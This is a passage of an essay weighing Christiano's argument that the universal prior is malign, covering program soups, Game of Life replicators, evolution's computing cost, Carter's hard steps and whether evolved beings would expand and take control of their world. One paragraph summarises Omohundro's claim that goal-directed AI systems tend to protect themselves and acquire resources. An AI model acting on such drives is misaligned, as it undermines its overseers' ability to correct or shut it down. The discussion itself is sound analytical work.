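Programs in a program soup cannot damage the machinery that runs them. The simulation keeps every tape at 64 bytes, returns the heads to the start before each run, stops endless loops and continues to choose pairs whatever the programs do. A replicator in the Game of Life has none of this protection. Its machinery is made of the same kind of cells as the debris around it, and a stray glider can destroy it.

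Some of these conveniences are optional. The 2024 team put 32,400 programs on a flat grid where each could interact only with programs up to two places away, and replicators still arose, spreading outwards as a wave. Such a soup is close to a cellular automaton whose cells each have 2^512 possible states. The team also replaced the separate programs with one tape of 65,536 bytes and started the processor at random positions on it. In the Brainfuck variants, replicators that copied themselves in a loop arose there too, as long as the write head started about a dozen bytes ahead.

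The change from pairs to a long tape was harder in Forth. The instruction set that had worked for pairs produced no replicators on the long tape, although a planted replicator took over. A different set produced them within about a minute and 180 billion instructions. The team says it has no general theory of which languages and environments allow replicators to arise, so some of the success may come from choosing among designs.

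All the successful versions have an indestructible processor and an easy way to copy bytes, so a program for such a world must include an interpreter. Nobody seems to have tried to write the shortest such program, but a rough estimate is 250 to 500 bits, assuming that each of the ten commands takes 15 to 30 bits to define and that the pairing, cutting and step limit take another 100 to 200. The starting bytes can come from the random tape, and a success rate of 40 per cent adds only 1.3 bits.

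That is two to four times Xu's budget of 128 bits, but still well inside his range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. At 500 bits the weight is about 10^-151. A universal machine whose own programs could already read and rewrite one another would need far fewer bits. Even at the higher figure, program soups are the best evidence that a program of a few hundred bits can reach the third step of the premise.

Cellular automata can do something similar if someone designs them to. In 1997, Chou and Reggia got replicating loops to emerge from random starting states, under a rule they had written for the purpose. The Game of Life is a harder test, because its rule is much shorter and Conway didn't design it around any replicator.

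### What random soups in Life turn into

A random soup in the Game of Life eventually settles into a thin scatter of still and oscillating patterns called ash. According to LifeWiki's *Soup*, about one cell in 35 is live in the ash when the starting density is between a quarter and a half.

Adam Goucher has run a census of such ash since February 2015. Volunteers' computers fill a 16 by 16 box with random cells in an otherwise empty grid, run this "soup" and record what remains. By June 2026, they had run more than 587 trillion soups and found 553,848 types of object, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*. Most of these are still lifes or oscillators, and very few have more than 50 live cells, according to Catagolue's own census page. By comparison, the first version of the linear propagator has 290,096 live cells.

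Even the rare objects that LifeWiki singles out are mostly unusual oscillators and spaceships, such as the loafer and the Coe ship. A few soups produce patterns that grow forever, such as Noah's ark, whose population increases in proportion to time. Catagolue's *Noah's ark* lists 967 sample soups that lead to it, but only one of them is an ordinary soup without symmetry. The growth follows a repeating cycle, so it adds live cells without producing anything new.

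LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Stats* lists the categories the census counts, including still lifes, oscillators, spaceships, long-lived patterns and linear growth. Replicators aren't among them. If none of the 587 trillion soups produced a replicator, the frequency is probably below one in 200 trillion, which corresponds to about 47 bits.

### Testing the 8 by 8 seed

Xu guessed that some pattern in an 8 by 8 box would lead to intelligent life, and Simon Ekström surveyed random soups of that size in 2016. LifeWiki's *List of common evolutionary sequences* gives the sequences that occurred most often. The most common one ends in four beehives, which are six-cell still lifes. The R pentomino came second, and the third sequence took 173 ticks to produce six blocks, five blinkers and two ponds.

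Some seeds of this size last much longer. One with 12 live cells in a 5 by 8 box, in the pattern collection at copy.sh, runs for 23,334 ticks. Ekström found a 13-cell pattern that runs for 29,126, but its box is 9 cells wide, one cell more than Xu's limit. Ekström's pattern develops into an older one called Lidka, which leaves 135 blinkers, 102 blocks, 57 beehives, 28 gliders and about fifty other small objects, according to LifeWiki. The extra time produces more debris of the usual kinds.

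The longest-lived pattern from soup searches starts with 98 live cells in a 16 by 16 box, runs for 52,514 ticks and ends with 5,054 live cells. According to LifeWiki's *List of long-lived methuselahs*, such patterns generally become exponentially rarer as their lifespan increases. At the usual ash density, that many live cells would cover about 176,000 cells of grid. Over 52,514 ticks, this gives about 10^10 combinations of place and time at which something could have formed by chance, enough to produce a particular pattern that takes about 33 bits to specify. The linear propagator takes roughly 300,000 bits to write out, so a seed that eventually settles has practically no chance of assembling anything like it. A much simpler replicator might exist in Life, but nobody has found one.

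Xu's guess therefore seems to need a seed whose activity never dies out and never settles into a regular pattern. No one knows whether an 8 by 8 box can hold one. The census doesn't rule it out, because the box allows 1.8 × 10^19 patterns. If the limit of one in 200 trillion applied to these seeds too, about 90,000 of them could still produce replicators. Counting a pattern and its rotations and reflections as one leaves 2.3 × 10^18 to test, which would take about 10,000 years at the census's recent pace. Some might also grow forever with no way to tell what they would become.

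The seeds that people have examined show no sign of replication, let alone evolution towards intelligence. The guess of eight bytes in Xu's budget survives only because people have tested so few of the possible patterns. A random field of unlimited size would not need a seed, but *Longest-Lived Soup Density in Conway's Game of Life* states as an expectation, not a theorem, that almost all such fields never settle.

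### After the first replicator

Intelligence would require evolution to keep producing more complex forms long after replication starts, a process researchers call open-ended evolution. In several experiments, the simplest copier took over instead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Walter Fontana's 1990 simulation, in which small functions acted on one another and the function that returns its input unchanged often became dominant. In Coreworld, a simulation from the same period, replicators of just two instructions often took over. A more complex replicator planted by the experimenters died out because it made too many errors copying itself.

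Thomas Ray created Tierra around 1990. He wrote the first replicator by hand and let its descendants mutate and compete for processor time and memory. Some evolved into parasites that depended on other replicators, and some formed symbioses. Because the replicators were part of one another's environment, new ways of living appeared without anyone specifying them. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting". A later system, Avida, explicitly rewards programs that perform extra computations by giving them more running time. It too starts with a hand-made ancestor, so neither system shows how replication begins.

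The second paper from July 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), starts from random code and adds a reward. The researchers filled 32 separate grids with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers for three test inputs interacted with its partner with a probability of up to 1, less a penalty for slowness. A program that failed did so with a probability of 0.3. Programs had to copy themselves, even if they passed the test. About one partner in twenty came from the whole population instead of from neighbouring cells.

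The first replicators to spread were long chains of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. They left no room for anything else, so the number of solved tasks fell as they took over. Then replicators appeared that used the block-copy instruction and needed only a few bytes, and programs began to both copy themselves and calculate. This second takeover also happened without the tasks, but more slowly. When the team disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, except for one that copies a single byte at a time, programs evolved an explicit copying loop instead. This change was reliable only with the tasks, and without them it was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

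The 2024 soups left open whether replicators would ever do more than copy themselves. Cicala and colleagues show that programs that start as random bytes can develop useful abilities alongside replication. But the experimenters chose the polynomials, the tests and the reward, so a program that simulates this world would need extra bits to specify them. Programs with built-in copying also did better on the harder tasks than programs that had to evolve it.

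The arrangement of the tasks also mattered. When the whole population worked on one polynomial at a time, it solved at most 15 of the simplest ones, despite having 32 times as many programs per task. Partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help. Programs solved the harder polynomials when they could occasionally move between grids and build on solutions to easier ones. A world with short laws would have to provide such easier problems without anyone arranging them.

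Cicala and colleagues attribute the limit on complexity in their soup partly to the 32-byte programs and partly to the lack of any way for programs to cooperate. Allowing longer programs would incur almost no penalty under the universal prior, because writing a million in place of 32 takes only a few more symbols. But evolution might not make use of the extra length, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems can produce on their own.

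## Evolution's computing bill and why the prior ignores it

In 16,000 epochs, a 2024 soup of 131,072 programs could execute at most about 9 × 10^12 instructions, while estimates of the computation in Earth's evolution start near 10^38 operations. Later soups ran for longer but still fell short by many powers of ten, so their failure to produce anything like intelligence is weak evidence about what evolution would do with more time. The universal prior weights programs by length, not running time, so running longer doesn't lower a program's weight, though specifying when to read the result may require a longer program.

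### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked what it would take to rerun the evolution of human intelligence on a computer. They counted neurons because a simulation has to compute each animal's behavior to determine which ones leave offspring. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there are 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between one arithmetic operation and about 10^10, depending on how detailed the model is. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. (The inputs they list seem to put the lower end of the speed nearer 10^34.)

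Cotra (2020) gives a better-known single total in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wanted a rough upper limit on the computation needed to train a very powerful AI system, and used evolution as one of six reference points. She took the typical ancestor since the first neurons to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time, that makes 10^25 operations per second. Multiplying by the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, gives a total of 10^41 operations.

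Both estimates start with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, so they leave out most of the history of life. Cotra acknowledges that she may have missed the precursors of neurons, and that simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out a bigger omission. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution has to compute the surroundings too, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. Sempere could not say how detailed the surroundings must be. A world like the video game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere might add far more computation than the rest of the simulation.

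In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt collected such objections and gave one estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. They also spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life, but made little progress. An estimate of the computation needed to simulate that world would be the most useful number for a defender of Christiano's premise.

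A rough figure for the Game of Life can stand in for the computation evolution needs. The third version of the linear propagator, a pattern that copies itself, takes about 89 million ticks per copy in a box of about 1.4 × 10^13 cells, so a plain simulation makes about 10^21 cell updates per copy. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If evolution in Life needed that many patterns of this size, it would take 10^51 to 10^61 updates. This total includes the surroundings, since everything in Life is made of cells, but it holds only if such patterns could evolve.

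| What the estimate counts | Operations | Doublings from a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 128 to 171 |
| Neurons, Cotra | 10^41 | 136 |
| Replicators in the Game of Life | 10^51 to 10^61 | 169 to 203 |
| Every molecule on Earth | 10^60 | 199 |

The last column gives the penalty, in bits, that Levin's measure adds for running time. Under the universal prior, every entry would be zero.

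### Carter's hard steps

All these estimates describe one successful run. If evolution on Earth was lucky, a typical run might take far longer or never get there.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it was lucky. His argument, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain it, starts from a coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. Evolution and the physics of stars have no obvious connection, so the time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence could be almost anything. Carter compared it with the Sun's lifetime:

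- If it is much shorter, intelligent beings should usually find themselves on a much younger planet than ours.
- If it is about the same, two unrelated processes happen to match, which he thought unlikely.
- If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence. The few that do must manage it before their star dies, and they will probably manage it late.

Only the last case makes our late arrival unsurprising, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very rare. He attributed the rarity to a few hard steps, each of which takes much longer on average than a planet has. If there are n such steps in a fixed order, step k takes T_k years on average and the planet has t years, the probability of completing them all is roughly

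P = t^n / (n! × T_1 × T_2 × ... × T_n)

With five steps of 100 billion years each and 5.5 billion years available, P is about 4 × 10^-9, or one planet in 240 million.

The model also predicts timing. If success requires n hard steps, then of the planets that succeed by time t, the proportion that have finished by an earlier time s is (s/t)^n. Humans arrived about halfway through the period that Carter allowed. Finishing that early has a probability of 1/2 with one hard step, 1/4 with two and 1/8 with three, so he settled on one or two. Later climate models suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for land plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years. This puts us 70 to 80 per cent of the way through and makes a larger number of steps plausible. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished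 as early as we did. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter reconsidered the number of steps, and also whether the origin of life was a hard step or whether the hard steps all came later.

Mills and colleagues list the most popular candidates for hard steps as the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. The model predicts roughly even gaps between hard steps. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three.

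We can't tell from the timing how hard any step was, though. Hanson illustrated this with someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. When all five are opened within the hour, the three hardest take about the same time, between 0.2 and 0.35 hours each. Shulman and Bostrom add that this would hold even if one lock had an expected time of a million years. So the history of life might suggest that there were five hard steps, but it sets no upper limit on how improbable they were.

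### Objections to the hard steps

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that evolution and the planet's history run independently. They propose that there were no hard steps. The early Earth was unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, and each became possible only when the environment had changed enough. On this account, we arrived late because the Earth became habitable for humans late in its history, and something like us may have been a probable outcome once it did.

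Mills and colleagues also question the inference that a trait is improbable because it evolved only once. A trait can look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler tried to avoid this mistake by requiring that many genes code for the trait, reasoning that such a trait seldom disappears without leaving traces. Mills and colleagues call their alternative testable but don't claim to have refuted the hard steps, and they concede that the even spacing fits Carter's model.

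Our Sun is a further difficulty for Carter's model. The probability of success grows as t^n, so with four hard steps, a planet whose star lasts twice as long has 16 times the chance. Stars smaller than the Sun last longer and are much more common, so most intelligent beings should orbit them. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that under the model we would be unlikely to find ourselves near a yellow star, unless planets that always keep one side towards their star are uninhabitable. Many planets of the smallest stars probably do keep one side towards their star, so the exception is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption.

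The argument is much weaker for toy worlds, because a step is hard only relative to a deadline, and a cellular automaton has no ageing sun to set one. If a step has a constant chance of happening per billion ticks, however small, it will almost certainly happen if the grid stays active for long enough. By the same formula, if there are five hard steps, a period a thousand times longer raises the probability by a factor of 10^15, until it approaches 1. A delay of the kind Mills and colleagues describe would also lengthen the run without lengthening the program.

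Evolution could still run out of time if the world settles down, as small random soups in the Game of Life usually do, or if a catastrophe wipes out life. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if life has a constant risk of extinction per period, its chance of surviving falls exponentially with time, while its chance of completing the steps grows only as t^n, so waiting longer for one population eventually stops helping. New populations would have to replace the ones that die, either in the same place or elsewhere on a large grid.

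### Observers see only the successes

Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets with life to a case where it evolves on one in 10^1000. In either case, every civilisation has a history in which evolution produced intelligence, so we can't infer from our own history which case is real.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our existence favours neither easy nor rare evolution. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like you they contain. Someone who starts out undecided would then consider easy evolution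 10^1000 times as likely as rare evolution, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence that it is rare.

Many people think this proves too much, because the same assumption would make anyone who gives any credence at all to the idea that infinitely many observers like themselves exist certain that it is true. So it seems unwise to rest a claim about evolution on it. It also wouldn't apply directly to the toy worlds, since we are not observers in a Game of Life grid.

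Even the pessimistic case doesn't refute the premise. Odds of one in 10^1000 correspond to about 3,322 bits, but a program needs only a few extra symbols to specify a world big enough to make up for them, as with Mayr's odds.

### Crows and octopuses

Our existence as observers guarantees that our ancestors had whatever intelligence requires, but it doesn't guarantee clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Those animals are therefore better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They also have good memories, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a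 crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the first nervous systems to clever animals like these was probably not very hard. The evidence covers only that stretch. All the clever animals inherited neurons, which evolved once, and their common ancestor may have had some less visible feature that made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages but rely on light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that the common ancestor already had. In slides on the same subject, Shulman adds that getting from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may itself be a hard step.

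No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as humans did by wiping out their closest relatives and becoming the dominant tool users.

Together, the animals make it unlikely that every small improvement in intelligence takes extraordinary luck. They give very little evidence about the chance of getting from a replicator to a neuron, which took most of evolution's time on Earth and has no precedent in toy worlds.

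### The price of a late date

A program that applies a rule forever doesn't need to specify the number of steps, so the instruction "repeat forever" is the same length whether intelligence appears after a million steps or 10^100. If the question is only whether life appears somewhere in the computation, a late appearance carries no penalty.

A long evolution can lengthen the program if the program must start reading its output after intelligent beings have appeared, because it may have to specify the step at which to start. An arbitrary number up to 10^100 takes about 332 bits to write out, plus a few to mark where it ends. The number 10^100 itself takes far fewer, because a program can store the 100 in seven bits and use a short instruction for the power. But numbers with such short descriptions are very rare. There are fewer than 2^51 programs of up to 50 bits, so they can specify at most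 about one in every 4 × 10^84 numbers up to 10^100.

The number of bits the program needs to specify a time when the beings exist depends on how long they last. Suppose they appear at an arbitrary moment around tick 10^100. If they survive until the tick count has doubled, a power of two will fall within their lifetime, and nine bits are enough to specify its exponent. If they survive for a shorter time L, the program must also specify enough leading binary digits of the date to pick a tick within that time, which takes about log2(10^100 / L) more bits.

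| How long the beings last, after appearing around tick 10^100 | Bits to name a moment within that time |
|---|---|
| As long again, or forever | 9 |
| One per cent as long | 16 |
| 10^50 ticks | 175 |
| 10^10 ticks | 308 |
| One tick | 341 |

The instructions that turn these bits into a date add a fixed amount to every row.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* requires intelligence to evolve fairly early, a condition Wyeth credits to Demski. This requirement is therefore stricter than it needs to be. Lateness alone adds very few bits, since moving the date from 10^100 to 10^1000 raises the first row only from 9 bits to 12. The program needs many more bits when a civilisation is brief compared with the time it took to arise, or when it must pick out one particular event. If humans lasted only 10,000 years on a planet 4.5 billion years old, finding them would take about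 19 bits beyond the rough date. If they lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable, it would take about two.

Inhabitants who wanted to influence the output could also act at round dates, which take fewer bits to specify. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds Christiano's reply that competing programs must also use bits to specify a date. For example, a program that predicts what someone will type next by simulating our universe must specify when to start reading. When comparing the two programs, only the difference in the number of bits needed to specify their dates matters, not the total for either one.

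So Demski's point still holds as a condition on how long control lasts. If life controls a world for a period comparable to the world's age, a late date takes few bits to specify, which is one reason the step from intelligence to lasting control matters so much to Christiano's argument.

### A prior that charges for time

Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, proposed an alternative called the speed prior. He imagined a process with limited resources that computes every possible universe, and asked which universes it would reach soonest. The fastest general method is a version of Levin's search, which interleaves all programs and gives an n-bit program about 2^-n of the time. A program that needs t steps by itself therefore finishes after about 2^n × t steps of the whole process. Schmidhuber postulated that everything the process has not computed by time T has a combined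 probability of 1/T.

A world that fits Xu's budget of 128 bits has a weight of about 3 × 10^-39 under the universal prior. If it reaches intelligence after 10^51 cell updates, the low end of the estimate for the Game of Life, the part of its history that contains intelligence has a weight of at most about 3 × 10^-90 under the speed prior. The running time reduces the weight of that part by at least 169 bits, which is more than the length of the whole program. The lifeless early part of the same history keeps most of its weight.

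The speed prior also removes the main step in Christiano's argument, letting a suitable pattern appear by chance on an enormous grid. For an 8 by 8 pattern with 100 empty cells on every side, computing a large enough grid adds more than 43,000 bits to the program's penalty under the speed prior, whereas writing the pattern's 64 cells directly into the program adds 64. Producing a pattern by chance is therefore penalized at least as heavily as specifying it, and Xu's unknown seed has to be found or written out.

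The speed prior has other consequences. It implies that the probability of our universe lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^-n, so the chance of its lasting a thousand times as long is about one in a thousand at best. It also implies that apparently random events such as radioactive decay follow some hidden pattern that a short, fast program can compute. Schmidhuber accepted both consequences and thought the speed prior might be the most plausible of the priors he studied. He penalized computing time because he thought whoever computes the universes has limited resources. Someone who uses the universal prior as a mathematical ideal needn't assume that anyone runs the programs.

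A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a cruder rule: consider only programs up to a certain length that finish within a fixed number of steps. The commenter pointed out that the resulting predictor's total error is still guaranteed to exceed that of any predictor within the limits by no more than that predictor's description length. Another commenter replied that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe, which is extremely wasteful of computation, and that the surviving programs would no longer be hypotheses about how the world works. The first commenter was content with a computable predictor that works well. A limit of 10^38 steps would exclude every program that simulates as many neurons as Earth's evolution used, however short the program.

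## Would evolved intelligence have goals and take control of its world?

Christiano expects life to expand wherever its world is hospitable, until beings with preferences control most of that world. The universal prior allows them unlimited time, but this helps only if they keep expanding and the laws of their world permit it. In the Game of Life, the best-studied toy world, nobody has shown that any pattern can withstand debris.

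### Why evolved beings might expand

Organisms that secure food, space and safety leave more descendants, so after many generations most of the population is good at competing for these things. If intelligence evolved because it helped organisms compete, they would probably keep using it to do so.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* relies on a second argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any AI system with a goal would protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the claim to intelligent agents in general. For example, a being that wants to build temples and one that wants to solve equations both need materials and energy, and neither can succeed if it is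 destroyed. The argument is weaker for goals that are easy to satisfy, because an agent that wants only a garden has little use for the resources of a galaxy, except perhaps for defence.

But a single expanding civilisation could cover most of the inhabited area, even if no others expand. Suppose a grid contains 1,000 civilisations. Of these, 999 stay within squares a million cells wide, and the other spreads by one cell every 10,000 ticks in each direction. After 10^12 ticks, its square is 200 million cells wide and covers about 98 per cent of all the inhabited area. This assumes that the others don't stop it and that it doesn't collapse.

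### Habits instead of goals

Natural selection gives organisms appetites and habits that led their ancestors to leave descendants, not the aim of leaving descendants. Moths circle lamps, and people eat more sugar than is good for them and use contraception. In many of the richest countries, birth rates have fallen below replacement level, although people there have more resources than their ancestors did. An intelligent species might therefore pursue no single goal, whereas Omohundro's argument is about systems that pursue one.

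This objection is weaker against Christiano than it first appears, because his consequentialists need only have preferences and act on them. Humans have a jumble of desires, yet they have settled every continent except Antarctica. It is harder to say whether expansion would continue for millions of years. Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, but Portugal and Spain went on exploring. Rivals can keep expanding after one power stops, but a civilisation with a single government and no rivals could stop for good.

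A civilisation could also destroy itself. The danger is greatest while it is small, because a war or plague that ends life in one place may not reach distant settlements. If only one civilisation in a thousand gets through this period, it takes about ten extra bits to specify a world where a lone civilisation survives, but almost none to specify a world where at least one of millions does.

### The silent sky

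The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and more than ten billion years old. A civilisation that spread at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. One explanation for this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is that civilisations don't expand.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, offers another explanation for why we see no other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a series of factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, with one best guess for each. The paper's toy example has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which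 makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But if the nine factors are drawn at random, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because several small factors together can make the product tiny.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These estimates use ranges based on current science and take into account the silence, meaning that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. If they are right, the silence should not surprise us even if every civilisation expands. It would mostly suggest that intelligence is rare, and a larger world can make up for that rarity. But the estimates depend heavily on how little we know about the origin of life. If biologists learned that intelligent life arises easily, the silence would become strong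 evidence against expansion.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and three colleagues assume that some civilisations expand. In their model, these "loud" civilisations appear at a rate that follows the hard-steps formula, spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising in it. New civilisations must therefore appear before the space is taken, which would explain why humans appeared so early in a universe whose smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. On this account, we see no loud civilisations because they expand at nearly the speed of light, which leaves only a short time between seeing them and meeting them. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and could reach us in 200 million to 2 billion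 years.

This is close to Christiano's picture but doesn't independently support it, because the model assumes expansion and uses the silence to estimate its speed. The model also relies on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues reject. It does give an estimate of how rare expansion might be. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if no more than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes loud. That probability corresponds to about 13 bits per civilisation.

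### Flint's control question

Whether beings could control a simple world also depends on its laws. Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, posed the problem for a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells. You choose the initial state of a 10^20 by 10^20 square in one corner, and coin tosses decide the rest. Can you choose the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10^60 ticks?

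The corner is one part in 10^20 of the grid's area. It has 2^(10^40) possible starting states, and with the rest of the grid fixed, each leads to one outcome. The whole grid has 2^(10^60) possible states, so most can't be reached from any of them. Flint therefore asks only for an approximate match to a target with a short description.

Richard Kennaway, a commenter, pointed out that no pattern can succeed every time. The random part might be empty except for a copy of the pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by half a turn. Life's rule would preserve this symmetry, so the pattern could never produce a smiley face, which lacks it. Flint therefore amended the question to require success for at least 99 per cent of random fillings.

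Rivals of this kind are extremely improbable. A grid of 10^60 random cells will probably contain any particular pattern of up to about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 box. Oscar Cunningham, a Life enthusiast who made this kind of estimate, thought boxes of about this size were almost certainly too small for anything clever.

A pattern that succeeded would have to be designed, so it wouldn't show that evolved beings could do the same. But Christiano's claim requires less control than Flint's question does, since beings can dominate a world without arranging every part of it into a picture. If no pattern can spread through debris in Life, Christiano's claim fails for Life on a random grid.

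### Cutting through ash

The random part of the grid soon settles into ash. Anything that spreads has to clear the ash, and every collision can create more. Cunningham fired gliders slowly at a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to carve a path. Instead, he got a "stalagmite of ash", in the words of another commenter who had seen the same thing with glider guns.

A single lane of gliders works better. In *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on a forum for Life enthusiasts, one participant used a script to fire gliders repeatedly into ash. With one glider every 200 or 1,000 ticks, the stream cut a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. Gaps of 30 or 100 ticks didn't seem to work. The path sometimes retreated for hundreds of cells, and some still patterns absorbed the gliders and blocked it. Alternating between two neighbouring lanes didn't widen the path in later tests,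 though it had seemed to at first.

At a gap of 200 ticks, the stream needed about 20 gliders, or 4,000 ticks, to advance one cell. Crossing Flint's grid at this speed would take 4 × 10^33 ticks, and he allows 10^60. The difficulty is reliability rather than speed, since a cleaner could be a trillion times slower and still finish in time.

One participant in the thread noted that a replicator only has to fail less than half the time. If a success leaves two machines and a failure leaves none, a 60 per cent success rate gives an average of 1.2 machines per attempt, so the population grows. Two-thirds of such lineages would still die out, but in a large enough world others would survive.

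In *Ash*, Shintyakov (2008) asked whether infinite fields of ash are stable. In response, Dave Greene, who later built the linear propagator, described how a cleaner, a machine that clears ash, might work. From behind a screen of blocks, it would test nearby space one cell at a time with a reaction that destroys the common objects. If the test produced no "all clear" signal, the machine would start again, and after repeated failures it would try a different reaction. Greene thought a reliable cleaner was very unlikely on the evidence he had, but added that a cleaner that copied itself more often than not might come to dominate an infinite grid.

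Enthusiasts had made a lot of progress in 2021, the year of Wade's prototype, and by the time Greene replied to Flint he thought a workable cleaner looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. It would not be foolproof, but it might succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Another commenter, JBlack, strongly expected that no pattern in Life could withstand a random grid, and that other automata would be much less fragile. Nobody has settled whether such a pattern exists. Even a working cleaner would leave open whether evolution could find one, since every design so far depends on what people know about common ash objects.

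### Storage, warning and fuel

A civilisation needs to keep its records and machinery intact, which is hard in Life, where one glider can ruin either. Cunningham suggested surrounding a construction with a border a million cells thick, in which scattered blocks would absorb stray gliders. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, hoped for a wall that would completely protect everything behind it, but nobody has shown that one exists.

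No region can be perfectly protected in a world where every region can be completely controlled. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) defines an automaton as physically universal if one can carry out any transformation of any finite region by choosing the starting state of everything outside it. Luke Schaeffer built a two-dimensional example in 2014, and *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) describes one made of a single row of cells. Janzing and Wocjan (2017) conclude in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* that nothing in such a world is completely safe, because unknown surroundings will eventually disturb anything that outsiders can control.

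The Game of Life is not physically universal, because nothing can produce the patterns that have no possible predecessor. Some still patterns also cannot be built by colliding gliders, and *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* shows one with 306 live cells. These exceptions hardly matter for a civilisation, which does not need to build every possible pattern.

Defence is easier if a warning arrives before the danger. On Earth, light from a storm or a predator reaches us well before they do. In Life, gliders travel as fast as anything can through empty space, so no signal can outrun them there. Signals can move faster through specially prepared material, but its builders would have to lay it out first and repair it after use. Flint replied that size can substitute for warning. Photons constantly strike us without warning but do little harm because our bodies are so much larger. Whether large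 structures in Life could withstand gliders in the same way is unknown.

Our physics is also reversible, so disorder in one place can decrease only if it increases somewhere else, and clearing an area requires fuel, such as sunlight or food. Christiano replied to Flint that under reversible laws the smiley-face task must be impossible on average, and can succeed only in special surroundings, such as a mostly empty world. Life isn't reversible, and a soup thins out into ash without any fuel, which is a reason to think the ash can be cleared too.

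Cunningham suggested Critters as a simple automaton closer to our physics. It is reversible and seems able to support computers. It also conserves a quantity that resembles energy, so a replicator in it would need food. Its rule updates the grid in two-by-two blocks, which have 16 possible arrangements. A reversible rule of this kind never sends two arrangements to the same one, so there are 16! such rules, and about 44 bits can specify any of them, compared with 18 for Life's rule.

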